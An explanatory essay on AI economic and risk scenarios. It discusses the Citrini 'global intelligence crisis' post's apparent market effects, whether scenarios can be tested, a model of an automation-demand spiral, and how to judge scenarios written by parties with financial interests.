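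Investors also had other reasons to sell. They were worried about President Trump's tariffs, and Anthropic announced that day that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. IBM's shares fell 13 percent, their biggest one-day drop since 2000, yet heise online's *Nervous stock markets* points out that the scenario didn't mention IBM. TheStreet Pro adds that the fall in cybersecurity shares had begun before the weekend was over. The timing is also a little odd, because the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged on Monday and briefly rose, as Sosnick (2026) notes in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*. However, many investors may not have read the post until later that day.

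The best evidence that the post mattered is which shares fell. The Edge Singapore reports that shares in the food delivery company DoorDash and in American Express fell by at least 6 percent. Neither COBOL nor tariffs seems likely to explain both falls. But the writers may have named companies that investors already considered vulnerable. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, told Oninvest that the post had reached investors already worried about AI's effects on existing companies.

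The scenario therefore probably contributed to the losses of the companies it named, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the wider fall. A researcher could test this by comparing those companies with similar ones the post didn't name, minute by minute as the post spread.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which listeners mistook for news. Media historians have since found that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic over Welles's broadcast, so the reports of this episode may also call for some caution.

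A one-day fall of about 1 percent is much smaller than the scenario's 38 percent, but a larger panic could help bring about part of the scenario. If share prices fell far enough, companies would find it harder to raise money and might replace staff with cheaper AI, which would reduce spending further. The scenario could also help prevent the crisis. In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah calls for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses. If governments introduced one and spending held up, the scenario would look like a false alarm.

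### Whether a scenario can be wrong

The preface to the Citrini post, reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, describes the post as "a scenario, not a prediction". The writers can say that they never predicted a crisis if 2028 is calm, and people will praise their foresight if there is one. Critics of scenarios object that a statement compatible with every outcome gives no information about the world.

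Defenders reply that a scenario is a tool, and that people can test its usefulness by comparing plans written with and without scenarios. This is a good answer only if somebody runs the test and judges usefulness by the quality of the plans rather than by the attention a scenario gets. Someone who wants a tax on AI, for example, might call the Citrini scenario useful because it got people talking about one.

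The objection also doesn't apply to the claims inside a scenario. A claim such as "if well-paid office workers lose their jobs to AI, reliable borrowers will default" can turn out to be false, even though nobody can refute "this might happen".

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) shows how to make such claims testable. Published less than three weeks after the Citrini post, it models a very similar crisis and is also presented as a stress test, not a forecast. It makes eleven predictions, each with a data source and a result that would count against it, but sets a deadline (the end of 2028) for only four. One prediction is that borrowers with excellent credit will fall behind on their mortgages in cities with many technology workers. It fails if late payments by such borrowers there are no more common than the national average.

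Some of the conditions make the scenario too hard to disconfirm. Chen predicts that unemployment will rise or wages will stagnate in occupations exposed to AI, but counts this as false only if those occupations do *better* than others. If they do equally well, the prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted. Wages in these occupations were already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before chatbots could have been the cause. After allowing for that earlier trend, Chen finds no statistically significant change. Chen counts the scenario as a whole as substantially disconfirmed only if four conditions all hold.

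Because Chen states the assumptions as numbers, readers can check them against the conclusions. In the model, job losses reduce spending, which pushes companies to automate more. This spiral becomes explosive if AI's capability grows faster each year than

*g* = *f* × (1 − *βc*) / (*βc*),

where *f* is how readily AI replaces labour, *β* is how strongly weak demand pushes companies to automate, and *c* is the share of wages that people spend. Chen's values are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.85, which give

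*g* = 0.15 × 0.745 / 0.255 = 0.44, or 44 percent a year.

New kinds of work for people would raise the threshold further. Chen illustrates the explosive case with growth of 40 percent a year, which is below the threshold, so either the formula or the description needs correcting. Readers could not find a mistake like this in a story without a formula.

### Telling a warning from advocacy

Suppose a security company sends the health ministry a scenario in which AI agents shut down hospitals in 2028, along with a price list for backup systems. The company's financial interest doesn't make the scenario wrong, and good warnings often recommend a response. But the ministry still needs to know whether the company would admit it if events contradicted the scenario.

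The ministry should first ask for the scenario's assumptions, such as how capable freely downloadable models will be and how often hospitals repair known flaws. If the danger disappears when one assumption changes slightly, the ministry should check that assumption before buying anything. It should then ask for dated signposts that could prove the company wrong, such as "by June 2027, agents will break into a test copy of a hospital network without human help". A prediction like "attacks will get worse" is too vague for that.

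*AI 2027* does fairly well here. Its authors dated its events and later graded them, offered bets to sceptics and welcomed rival scenarios, including a reader's more optimistic timeline. In the summary reposted by Manuel, they call the story their "best guess", which makes it hard for them to claim later that it was only one possibility. Inference Magazine's piece, also titled *AI 2027*, still finds that people can read the scenario as fiction meant to win them over to the authors' beliefs. Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo about using scenarios both to seek the truth and to persuade people, wants a wider range of visions of AI's future.

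Rival scenarios are most useful when they come from people with different interests. Two days after the Citrini post, Flight (2026) published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, for the trading firm Citadel Securities. Readers could then compare two accounts of the same economy, although both came from people who work in finance.

They also needed to know who stood to profit. Van Geelen said that Citrini had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, and that its model portfolio included AI-related companies such as Nvidia. That removes one obvious motive for Citrini but doesn't cover Shah, chief investment officer of a different firm. Writers should disclose such holdings in the scenario itself, before anyone trades on it. Research groups should likewise disclose their funders and former employers.

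The ministry could also ask the security company to describe a future in which its backups would be a waste of money. If the company refuses, the ministry should have someone else write that scenario before signing a contract.
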